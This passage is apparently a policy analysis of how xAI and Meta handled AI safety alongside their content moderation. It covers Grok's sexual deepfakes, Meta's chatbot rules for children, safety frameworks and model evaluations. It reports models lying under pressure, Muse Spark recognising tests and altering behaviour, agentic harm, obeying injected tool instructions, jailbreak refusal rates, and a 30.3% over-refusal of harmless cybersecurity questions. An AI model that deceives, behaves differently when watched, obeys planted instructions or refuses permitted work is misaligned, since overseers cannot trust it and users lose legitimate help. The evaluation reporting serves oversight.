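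The restrictions were much weaker outside X. The company promised to block such images in the Grok app wherever they were illegal, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make them. In June 2026 Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities, and of an American politician, still accessible on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported Wired's findings and added that SpaceX, in its stock market listing documents, had put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

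After the scandal, xAI began hiring for its safety team. One advertised job involved building machine-learning models to detect "violative content in areas like abuse, spam, and child safety". That work closely resembles what the safety engineers Twitter had lost used to do.

xAI has also taken users to court. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first case of this kind, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. By late November it had brought at least three such suits.

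People suing xAI argue that the company itself is responsible. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that several plaintiffs allege Grok made naked images from photographs taken of them as children. On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, both Democrats, sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection laws.

AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports Virginia's argument that most large AI developers had designed their products so they could not produce sexualised images, while xAI's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone underage. Virginia also accuses X of misleading the public about the January restrictions, and argues that limiting the tool to subscribers merely made the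 abuse profitable. The attorney general wrote, "For these Defendants, weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature." These are allegations, and both states relied heavily on press reports. xAI replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent", that it acts against accounts that try to break its safeguards, and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics.

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok during the scandal. California's attorney general, Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations. The Commission's case was still open in early December 2026, when a new European ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

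European law requires X to identify and reduce the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of the three reports X had filed under this requirement mentioned Grok. X's staff, meanwhile, were warning management about the chatbot. The omission bears on the firm's records on both trust and safety and model risk. One of the reports called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a low risk.

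### The framework and the model cards

Outsiders can judge xAI's handling of severe risk mainly from its safety framework and its model cards. A model card, also called a system card, describes one model and reports its test results.

xAI was slow to publish both. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it promised, along with other leading labs, to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. The following February xAI (2025) issued a draft framework that covered only future models not yet in development, and said an updated version would follow within three months. It took six. In between, on 9 July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a public safety report, which Fortune (2025) described as an apparent break with industry standards. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and the finished framework are both dated 20 August, six weeks after the release.

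The delay mattered because the public had used Grok 4 for six weeks with no published results to judge it by, and the card showed that the model outperformed human experts on some biology tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in a virus laboratory, human experts score 22.1%, while Grok 4 scored 60% through the developer interface and 71% on the web. It also beat experts at finding mistakes in biological protocols. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and said it had added filters that block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons.

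In the framework, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a restricted set of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI wrote with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It must also lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful, asks for its beliefs separately, and compares the two answers.

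The first condition is sensible, but the Grok 4 card gives no score for it, so readers cannot check whether the model passed. The second is very lenient, since Grok 4 met it despite lying in 43% of cases, and a model that lied in 49% would have met it too. Lying under pressure is also only loosely related to whether a model would escape its makers' control, which is the risk xAI used the test to address.

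The framework also describes X as a safety asset. xAI argued that staff can spot risks and respond quickly because Grok answers people in public there. If so, sharing a company with a platform would make a lab safer. But X users had publicly complained about the undressing requests two months before xAI published this argument, and Grok was still fulfilling them the following January. Public monitoring would help even less with severe risks, since someone who wants help with a pathogen will ask in private. xAI conceded in the framework that private use makes user reports less valuable than they are on social media.

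In xAI's own tests, Grok 4 refused nearly every harmful request, even when testers used tricks to get around its safeguards. Microsoft sells access to Grok 4 to its cloud customers, so it had little reason to exaggerate the model's faults. But it found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and offered in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety tests. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because Microsoft compared Grok 4 with rivals and xAI tested it alone.

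xAI's later model cards are fuller. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes much the same testing as Grok 4's card. For the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026), outside evaluators checked an early version of the model for deception and for willingness to help with catastrophic harm. xAI's own tests had mixed results.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 27% |
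| Carries out malicious multi-step tasks (AgentHarm) | 14% | 30% |
| Obeys hostile instructions planted in its tools (AgentDojo) | 2% | 33% |

xAI may not have run the tests in the last two rows the same way for both models, so the results may be less alarming than they look. It tested Grok 4 with written instructions to refuse harmful requests, and the later card does not mention any such instructions. xAI did acknowledge that Grok 4.20 had become better at following the instructions of whoever deploys it, which made it easier for a malicious deployer to misuse.

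By July 2026 xAI was describing similar abilities in a different tone. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test, again about three times the expert figure. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) called the model's knowledge of this kind "solid but sub-threshold". Yet the framework then in force, which xAI (2026) had issued two weeks earlier, no longer contained any. The December 2025 version, which xAI (2025) wrote to comply with a new Californian law, had kept both numerical thresholds.

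The 2026 framework is better in other ways. It adds large-scale manipulation to the listed risks, requires a full risk assessment at least once a year and makes testing a condition of public release. It also strengthens protection against cyberattacks. In 2025 xAI relied on the model's trained refusals because Grok was a weaker hacker than a human professional. xAI now accepts that current models can give attackers real help, and has added filters and monitoring. The change was timely, because Grok 4.5 with its safeguards off scored 80.4% at exploiting known software flaws, compared with 73.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But outsiders now have to trust xAI's judgements, because the new framework no longer gives a number they can check its promises against.

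### What former employees allege

Several former employees describe a company that cared much less about safety than these documents suggest. They spoke to The Verge in early 2026, after half of xAI's founders had left, and The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* summarises what they said. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk had pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring to "improve speed of execution".

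xAI had built bioweapon filters and published test results, so "zero safety" can't be literally true. But people who have just left a company in frustration may exaggerate its faults and still describe its owner's attitude correctly. The claim about censorship is the important one here, and it comes second-hand from an anonymous source.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued in a California state court in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). He says he repeatedly complained to supervisors that xAI was failing to prioritise safety while developing Grok, and that the company fired him in September 2025, before he could give a planned presentation on the subject to its leaders.

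In its August 2025 framework, xAI said employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously and would be protected from retaliation. If Kim is right, the firing came within weeks of that written promise. The December version repeated the promise. The June 2026 version lists staff reports as one way of learning about incidents but no longer promises protection. This leaves employees who report breaches with less to rely on, though it doesn't support Kim's account of what happened in 2025.

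### One owner, lost capacity or competition

There are at least three possible explanations for what happened at xAI. Musk may dislike safety rules in general, which would make him a common cause of both companies' records. X may have lost the people who could have kept Grok in check. Or xAI may have rushed its safety work because it was behind its rivals, in which case X's moderation record has little to do with xAI's conduct.

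Much of the evidence points to Musk personally. The surge in images began with his own posts, and he kept celebrating Grok's growth while women were asking for their pictures to be taken down. Ashley St. Clair, a writer whom users targeted with Grok-made images, told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk often showed her messages telling xAI engineers to make Grok more "based" (roughly, less politically correct). She was also in a custody dispute with him, so she is not a neutral witness. Both companies also broke promises. Musk announced a moderation council at Twitter that was never formed, and xAI missed its own deadline for a safety framework and restricted Grok less than X had said it would.

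But a general hostility to safety does not fully explain xAI's behavior. xAI kept sexual material away from Grok until 2025, whereas a lab hostile to safety in general would have been lax from the start. Nor has it been equally careless about every kind of harm, as it would have been if Musk regarded all safeguards as censorship. Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014 and campaigned for stricter regulation, and xAI built narrow filters against biological weapons in the same summer that it trained Grok to talk about sex.

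Competition explains both of these facts better. Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app store, and Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) described xAI as being in an accelerating race to satisfy its investors. After leaving his government post in May 2025, Musk spent much of his time at xAI's offices and promoted a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to Grok. Within weeks xAI launched Ani, a flirtatious anime companion instructed to be jealous and possessive of the user. xAI loosened the rules that held back usage and built filters where they would drive away few users, as one would expect of a lab driven by commercial incentives. Haste would also explain why xAI published the model card six weeks after releasing the model.

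The strategy seems to have worked. Average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December, and the app reached Apple's top ten.

Competition does not explain why xAI went so much further than its rivals. David Evan Harris, who left Meta's responsible AI work in 2023, told Siddiqui and colleagues that companies across the industry were loosening limits on realistic images of real people as they tried to show growth. Yet the largest AI companies still typically had strict rules on such images. xAI was behind and could have tried to catch up in other ways, but Musk chose to loosen its limits on these images over the objections of X's safety staff.

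Lost capacity is the weakest of the three explanations for the image episode. X's remaining staff recognised the problem early and said so, which suggests that X had enough expertise to foresee the harm and that management ignored their warnings. Filters that only recognise known images would have missed Grok's pictures even on a fully staffed platform. Once the company decided to act, the share of revealing images on X fell below 10% within about a week. Lost capacity may matter more for the slower failures, namely the confusion over whom to contact and the explicit images still on Grok's website in June.

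The most likely explanation combines competition with Musk's attitude. Competition explains which rules xAI loosened and when, while Musk's attitude explains how far it went and why internal warnings had so little effect. Nobody can confidently separate the two influences while Musk runs both X and xAI. It would be a much better test if xAI had a new chief executive and faced the same rivals.

In early 2025, someone who knew only X's moderation record could have guessed that xAI would have loose rules on offensive content, few safety staff and commitments that slipped. They would probably not have expected the bioweapon filters or the increasingly detailed model cards. The image episode shouldn't count as full confirmation, because it happened largely on X, subject to X's rules and moderation, and so is partly a continuation of X's own record. On severe risk, which gives a more independent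 comparison, xAI's tiny safety team and late model card for Grok 4 resemble X's record, while the filters and the outside testing of Grok 4.20 do not.

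## Meta: looser moderation rules, chatbot rules and tests for dangerous capabilities

Meta loosened its moderation in January 2025, a little over two years after Musk's cuts at Twitter. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and left users to add corrections through Community Notes, a system that X had made popular. It also relaxed its rules on what people may say about gender and sexual identity. Many people saw the changes as an attempt to appease the new Trump administration, according to AFP's *Watchdog* (2026). AFP has a stake in this because it works with Meta's fact-checking programme in other countries.

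Meta is easier to study than X because it has kept publishing measurements of rule-breaking content. Its AI lab has also published long reports on how it tests models for dangerous capabilities, so outsiders can compare the two records over roughly the same period.

### Fewer removals, more violent content

Since January 2025, Meta's software has searched mainly for illegal content and severe violations, and the company has relied more on user reports to find milder ones. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company had been removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two removals in ten were mistakes. It switched off error-prone automated systems while it worked on them, and raised the confidence threshold for others to act.

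Meta says that mistaken removals in the United States had halved by the end of March. Over the same months, bullying content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta called both increases small. They were small in absolute terms, at one to three extra views in every 10,000, but violent and graphic content had become nearly 40% more common.

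Meta first attributed part of this to users sharing more bullying posts in March and more violent content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a further rise in violent content that spring to changes Meta had made to reduce mistakes. This is better evidence of cause than anyone has for Twitter, because Meta can see which posts its systems stopped removing and had no reason to exaggerate its own responsibility.

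Facebook (2019) explained that staff estimate prevalence by sampling the content that users saw, labelling it against the rules, and calculating how much of it broke them. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one view.

The sample includes posts that nobody reported and no software caught, which a count of removals would miss. But outsiders cannot repeat the estimate because Meta's exact method remains unclear, as *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) noted.

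Looser rules can also hide a rise in hateful posts, because reviewers apply the rules in force at the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in every 10,000 views are of hateful posts and that a new rule permits four of those ten. If hateful posts of every kind then become 50% more common, they account for 15 in every 10,000 views, but only nine of those are of posts that still break a rule, so published prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.09%.

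The problem is most serious for hateful conduct, where Meta did relax its rules. In June 2026 a spokesman told AFP that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025". That could be true even if users saw more of the posts that the old rules banned. A comparison between quarters of 2025 would also lack a baseline from before the change. Meta could measure the difference by labelling one sample of posts under both sets of rules.

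The data series on violent content is more useful because the January 2025 rule changes were about speech on topics such as gender, not about gore.

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | Users shared more; Meta was trying to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
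| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The figure tripled in eighteen months, but users' exposure may have risen less than that. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had retrained the people who label the samples, which affects how many violations they find. The explanation is credible because something similar had happened before the political change, when Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed an earlier rise in violent content to better-trained labellers. Meta planned to start using AI in 2026 to help measure prevalence, which would cause a second break in the series.

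The fall at the end of 2025 is more informative than the overall trend. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes it to adjusted detection software, which apparently cut violent content by about a fifth in one quarter. If stricter detection lowers exposure that quickly, looser detection probably raised it. Other categories did better. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, after Meta began using large language models to find posts it had been missing (Meta, *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026).

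The gain in accuracy is harder to judge because Meta also removed less content, which would reduce the number of mistakes even if the error rate stayed the same. A better measure is the share of removed items that broke the rules, which Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines and the company began publishing in late 2025. The December 2024 estimate of one or two mistakes in ten implies a share of 80–90%. The published share was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and about 91% and 92% by mid-2026. Worldwide accuracy therefore seems to have improved, but by much less than the 75% cut in mistakes that Meta reported for the United States.

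### Threats, scams and the protection of children

The Center for Countering Digital Hate analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of Congress, comparing the six months before Meta's changes with the six months after. Social Media Today reports that violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and hateful comments from 6,900 to 30,000. Abusive comments of all kinds rose from 24,000 to 78,000, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026).

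Weaker enforcement is only one possible cause of the increase. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the researchers also pointed to users seeing more political content. A new president took office in the same month as the policy change, which would have produced angry comments whatever Meta did.

ADL, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, collected 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between 1 January and 7 April 2025. It used software to identify the antisemitic ones, which averaged 6.5 a day until 4 February and nearly 30 a day afterwards, according to The Jerusalem Post. A jump this sharp could reflect a change in Meta's systems, but 4 February was also the day President Trump, alongside Israel's prime minister, proposed that the United States take over Gaza.

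Both studies are compatible with Meta's claim that hateful conduct did not become more prevalent. People post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram each quarter, so a few thousand extra threats would barely change a platform-wide average, however frightening they were to the recipients.

Advertising is a more damaging part of the record. *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, the Pulitzer Prizes' summary of the reporters' winning work, describes internal documents in which Meta projected that 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta also estimated that it showed users 15 billion scam advertisements a day. Publicly, it reported removing 159 million scam advertisements in all of 2025. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one advertisement can appear many times, but the internal estimate gives a much better idea of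 the scale. Iyer's argument about commercial incentives would predict this weak enforcement against paying customers.

Meta said it would still search for severe violations and hide bullying and other harmful content from teenagers. Its reports of child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house for such cases rose from 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.6 million in the fourth. The rise may reflect more abuse as well as better detection, but the reports show that Meta kept looking for and reporting cases. Someone who knew only this record would have expected Meta's chatbots to tolerate offensive speech and to be strict about protecting children.

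### What the chatbots could say to children

In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed an internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", setting out what staff and contractors should accept from Meta's chatbots. The full story in Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, quotes a rule permitting a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One example of an acceptable answer praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

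Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the internal chatbot standards, so the company had consulted the people who might have objected. The standards were also detailed, running to more than 200 pages, whereas Meta's public policy for AI was brief.

The chatbot rules read much like a moderation manual, with sample requests and narrow distinctions between acceptable and unacceptable answers. A chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, although other rules banned hate speech. It could claim that a living member of the British royal family had an invented disease if it added that the claim was untrue. If a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, the rules suggested a picture of her holding an enormous fish instead. If a user asked for a picture of a man disembowelling a woman, the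 chatbot could show him threatening her with a chainsaw but not using it.

Distinctions like these make some sense for a moderator, who has to weigh a user's freedom to speak before deleting a post, but less for a company deciding what its own chatbot may say. Evelyn Douek, who studies speech regulation at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling material differs from producing it. If Meta's moderation habits did carry over to its chatbots, the harm may have come from applying these distinctions to the chatbots' own output.

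Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Stone conceded that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently and had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. Meta declined to share the revised document. Three departments had approved the original, and it is hard to see how all three missed an error. Senator Edward Markey, who had warned Meta about chatbots and minors in 2023, called the inclusion of the examples involving children inexplicable.

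Court documents have since suggested that Meta deliberately let minors use romantic chatbots. New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta over harm to children and obtained staff emails and messages. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* reported in January 2026 that, according to these documents, Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but met resistance from the leaders of the generative AI group, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*.

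The documents show that Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations with younger teenagers, though Storyboard18 reports that he otherwise favoured an approach based on "choice and non-censorship". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, warned that sexualised conversations could become teenagers' main use of the chatbots and cause a backlash. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* quotes the state's allegation that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its integrity staff's recommendations. Stone replied that the attorney general had chosen documents selectively and misrepresented how the company made its decisions. A plaintiff will naturally select emails that favour its case, but the warnings are in the staff's own words.

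The case went to trial in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in a recorded deposition, the state's lawyers confronted Zuckerberg with internal messages about "problematic" and addictive use of Facebook going back to 2008. Meta's lawyers had tried to keep testimony about the chatbots out of the trial.

Meta tightened its rules in stages. Soon after the Reuters story, it changed its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers, according to The Decoder. In October it announced controls that would let parents turn off private chats with AI characters, but not with the main Meta AI assistant. Parents would also be able to see the topics their children discussed, but not the full conversations (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until it had built a version for them that would keep to subjects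 such as education and sport (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*).

The suspension was a much stronger response than xAI's partial limits on Grok's images, but each step came after outside pressure. By January the Federal Trade Commission and the Texas attorney general were investigating, and the New Mexico trial was about to begin, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026). Meta's own staff had asked for parental controls by March 2024.

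### The Responsible AI team and the risk reviewers

By then Meta had weakened two groups that might have caught such problems. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team, which studied bias and other social effects of the company's systems, and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products. Meta said the team's members would continue to support responsible development across the company.

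The move could have helped, since specialists inside a product group hear about plans earlier. But they also had to answer to the managers whose products they assessed, and within two years the product side of the company had produced the chatbot standards. As at Twitter, the break-up is weaker evidence about severe risk, because the team did not work on it.

The second group reviews new products and features for risks to users before launch. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. In October 2025, the company cut jobs among the staff who carry them out. Meta still lists a mandatory risk review for every launch among the protections for its AI models. How much protection that review provides now depends partly on how well the automated reviews work.

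### Two frameworks

Meta published its first safety framework for severe AI risks, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025, weeks after it loosened its moderation rules. Like xAI, it had promised a framework at the Seoul summit the year before. If one leader's attitude governed both kinds of safeguards, Meta should have loosened both, but it made new commitments on severe risk while it relaxed moderation.

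The first framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026 Meta replaced it with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control. The company sorts each model into one of three levels, judging it before any safeguards are in place:

- **Moderate or lower**: the model could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios that Meta has defined. Meta may release it.
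- **High**: releasing the model could substantially contribute to one. Meta may release it only after safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical**: continuing to develop the model could itself substantially contribute to such a scenario, or releasing it would make one possible in a way nothing else does and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta may continue development only if the risk is within "acceptable levels".

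The first framework used blunter labels, "do not release" for high-risk models and "stop development" for critical-risk ones. The difference is small for high-risk models, because Meta could always release one after reducing the risk. The difference is larger for critical-risk models, where the default has shifted from stopping development to continuing with safeguards. Neither version contains a numerical limit like the ones xAI once had.

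Meta counts a danger as catastrophic only if its effects would be devastating, new, plausible enough to simulate, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It leaves harms that build up gradually to what it calls "other safety and integrity processes". Under these criteria, the framework does not cover a teenager's growing attachment to a chatbot, however many teenagers are affected.

The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk are in charge of the process. They set a model's risk level before safeguards and judge whether it is safe to release. Meta is also developing a way for employees to report breaches anonymously, with protection against retaliation, a promise xAI dropped in 2026. But those reports will go to the same two executives, who may have made the decision an employee is complaining about.

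### From "high risk" to release

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division Meta set up in 2025. Meta announced the new framework and a safety report on the model on 8 April 2026, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* runs to more than 150 pages, but is dated 28 April.

Meta judged Muse Spark high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and moderate or lower for cyberattacks and loss of control. It first gave early versions to a small percentage of users. Even at full release, Meta offered the model only through its own products. It gave outside developers no interface, which they might have used to build the model into software that acts on its own.

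The report contains some unflattering results. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, found that it recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. A model that can do this might behave well only during tests. Meta followed up and found signs that this awareness had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. In another test, which gives a model a chance to do harm while working as an agent, Muse Spark did harm in 47.7% of cases, while the comparable OpenAI and Anthropic models never did. Meta responded that Meta AI did not yet let the model work in this way.

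Meta did open the model to developers three months later. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes how the company went from finding high risk to releasing the model.

The capability tests mostly used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which had not been trained to refuse requests. The results estimate what a person could get from the model if every safeguard failed.

| Test (scores out of 100) | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
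|---|---|---|---|
| Practical problems in a virus laboratory | 49.7 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| Biological design with specialist software | 39.2 | 55.2 | 67.4 |
| Hacking puzzles (Cybench) | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| Reproducing flaws in real software (CyberGym) | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 |
| Long attacks across several machines | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 |

The virology score was more than twice the 22.1% that human experts achieve, and Meta kept its finding of high risk for chemical and biological weapons. For hacking, a model that does well on the Cybench puzzles has to take harder and more realistic tests. Muse Spark 1.1 did poorly on some of these. Given known flaws and two hours for each, it built a working attack in 5 of 869 cases, compared with 216 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta still said it could not rule out high risk and treated the model as though it had reached that level. The same month, SpaceXAI made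 the opposite judgement about biology for a Grok model with a higher virology score.

Because of the high-risk finding, Meta had to add safeguards. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added filters around it, and set up systems to track users' behaviour over time and deter those who persist. Meta then tested the finished product on a set of prompts about dangerous biology. The product refused 97.7% in English, 96.0% across several languages and 96.8% when testers used standard tricks to get around the safeguards. GPT-5.5 refused 69.2% of the English prompts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94.9%. In conversations about misusing computers, attackers succeeded 2.8% of the time against Meta's product and between 31.6% and 42.5% against three rivals.

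Meta concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower. It gave a small group of outside users access to the model, then released it on 9 July. The behaviour that had looked worst in April had also improved. The rate in the test of harmful conduct by agents fell from 47.7% to 1.1%, and the success rate of hostile instructions hidden in the model's tools fell from 11.9% to 0.7%.

The last step, from refusal rates to a verdict of moderate risk, is the weakest. Meta requires "substantial refusal" of attacks but has not said what percentage would be too low. A refusal rate of 97.7% means about one dangerous request in 43 gets through, and a determined person can ask again. The verdict therefore depends heavily on monitoring, which Meta keeps mostly secret so that attackers cannot learn to avoid it. This secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the safeguard that matters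 most against persistent misuse.

Outside organisations helped with the tests, but two Meta executives make the release decision. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wrote the biology tests, the company Faculty helped design the one involving specialist software, and the security firm Irregular supplied simulated network attacks. Meta ran most of these tests itself. Apollo Research and the security firm Gray Swan did their own testing. An outside team also found a handful of ways around the first model's safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before launch.

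Both models started with restricted access, but it is unclear whether a test result ever delayed a release. Meta also kept Muse Spark's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, private. It had let anyone download its earlier Llama models, and people who have a model's weights can train it to stop refusing requests. Meta tested the first Muse Spark on the assumption that users would not have its weights. Keeping them private may be the most important safeguard, though companies also do this when they want to sell access.

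Meta disclosed much less about product harm. It published dozens of scores on biology and hacking but gave no figures for everyday content safety. It said only that it had tested Meta AI widely and that the assistant met internal standards, set partly by comparison with competitors. Those tests covered child safety, among other policies, so outsiders learned least about the kind of harm that had been exposed in Meta's chatbots eight months earlier.

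### Why the two strands diverged

Meta was careless about a harm it had dealt with on its platforms for years and more careful about dangers it had never had to moderate. New staff explain part of this difference. In 2025 Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Summer Yue, the contact for the first Muse Spark report, had led safety research at Scale. Nathaniel Li, the contact for the second, was the lead author of a widely used test of dangerous knowledge that both reports include. The new staff are specialists in testing models rather than former moderators. But Meta published its first framework before any of them arrived, so their arrival can explain the depth of the later reports better than the decision to have a framework.

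A separate lab might also develop its own habits, and the generative AI leaders who resisted parental controls ran an earlier organisation. But the lab is far from fully separate. Zuckerberg is in charge of the whole company, and Muse Spark now powers Meta AI, the assistant that the chatbot standards governed. Meta also says it has turned its trust and safety guidelines into principles that the model learns, along with the reasons for them. This is the clearest case so far of moderation work directly shaping an AI model. It could make the model's answers more consistent, but the model would also learn any bad judgements in the guidelines.

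The timing of Meta's changes to both its chatbots and its handling of model risk is consistent with legal pressure. The Californian law that led xAI to rewrite its framework in December 2025 also applies to Meta. It requires large developers to publish a framework, report on new models, tell the state about risks from models they use internally, and give employees a way to raise concerns. Meta's 2026 framework includes all of these. Meta suspended teenagers' access to the chatbots after investigations had begun and a trial date had been set. However, the law does not require the 150 pages of results that Meta published, or the comparisons with rivals, in which Meta sometimes comes last.

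The best explanation for the contrast is how much each measure hurts Meta's business. As at xAI, strict refusals on biological weapons lose Meta almost no business. When Meta AI ran on the first Muse Spark, its faster mode wrongly refused 30.3% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, and users would not tolerate that error rate on a subject they cared about. Clegg expected romantic chatbots to be popular with teenagers, and restricting them meant giving up use that Meta wanted. A test report takes some researchers' time and causes a little embarrassment, and a firm can publish one without letting it change any decision, a gap that organisational researchers call decoupling. Meta's decision to treat Muse Spark 1.1 as a high cyber risk on mixed evidence suggests that the tests do affect what it does, but the safeguards that followed did not stop it from selling the model.

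What each safeguard cost Meta would have been a better guide to its conduct than its moderation record. Those costs would have suggested lenient rules for companion chatbots, weak action against scam advertisements and strict refusals on biological weapons. The moderation record alone, with its special protections for teenagers, would have wrongly suggested strict rules for the chatbots and given no guidance on biological weapons.

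## Google and Microsoft: AI ethics teams dismantled, safety work continued

Google and Microsoft each broke up or reorganised an AI ethics team, as Twitter and Meta did. Google and Microsoft both later published safety frameworks, and Google now tests its models extensively for dangerous capabilities, although outsiders tend to see the end of an ethics team as a sign that the company has stopped caring about safety.

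News reports use the word "dissolved" for three different events. A company can end the work. It can move the work, usually by sending the staff to product groups. Or it can keep the work going but give the people who do it no power to block a release. To tell these apart, an outsider has to find out where the staff went, whether they still do the same job, and who can overrule them.

### The language-model paper at Google

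Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, part of its research division. In 2020 they wrote a paper about the risks of large language models with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. A draft that MIT Technology Review (2020) obtained from Bender warned that training these models uses a lot of energy, that their training data had grown too large for anyone to check for racist and sexist language, and that fluent text could fool people into thinking a model understands what it writes.

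Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper, and within weeks she was no longer employed there. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces her last message to colleagues and the reply from Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division.

Gebru wrote that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comment and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she started writing. For two months she heard nothing from them except requests for updates. Then, at a meeting called with about two and a half hours' notice, her manager's manager told her to retract the paper by 27 November. The objections were in a confidential document that her manager could read to her, but she could not know who had written it.

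Dean said the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google requires two weeks' notice, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers found that it ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met several conditions, such as naming everyone it had consulted, and Google accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Her message had accused the company of paying lip service to diversity, and Fortune (2020) reported that her managers had called it "inconsistent with the duties of a manager".

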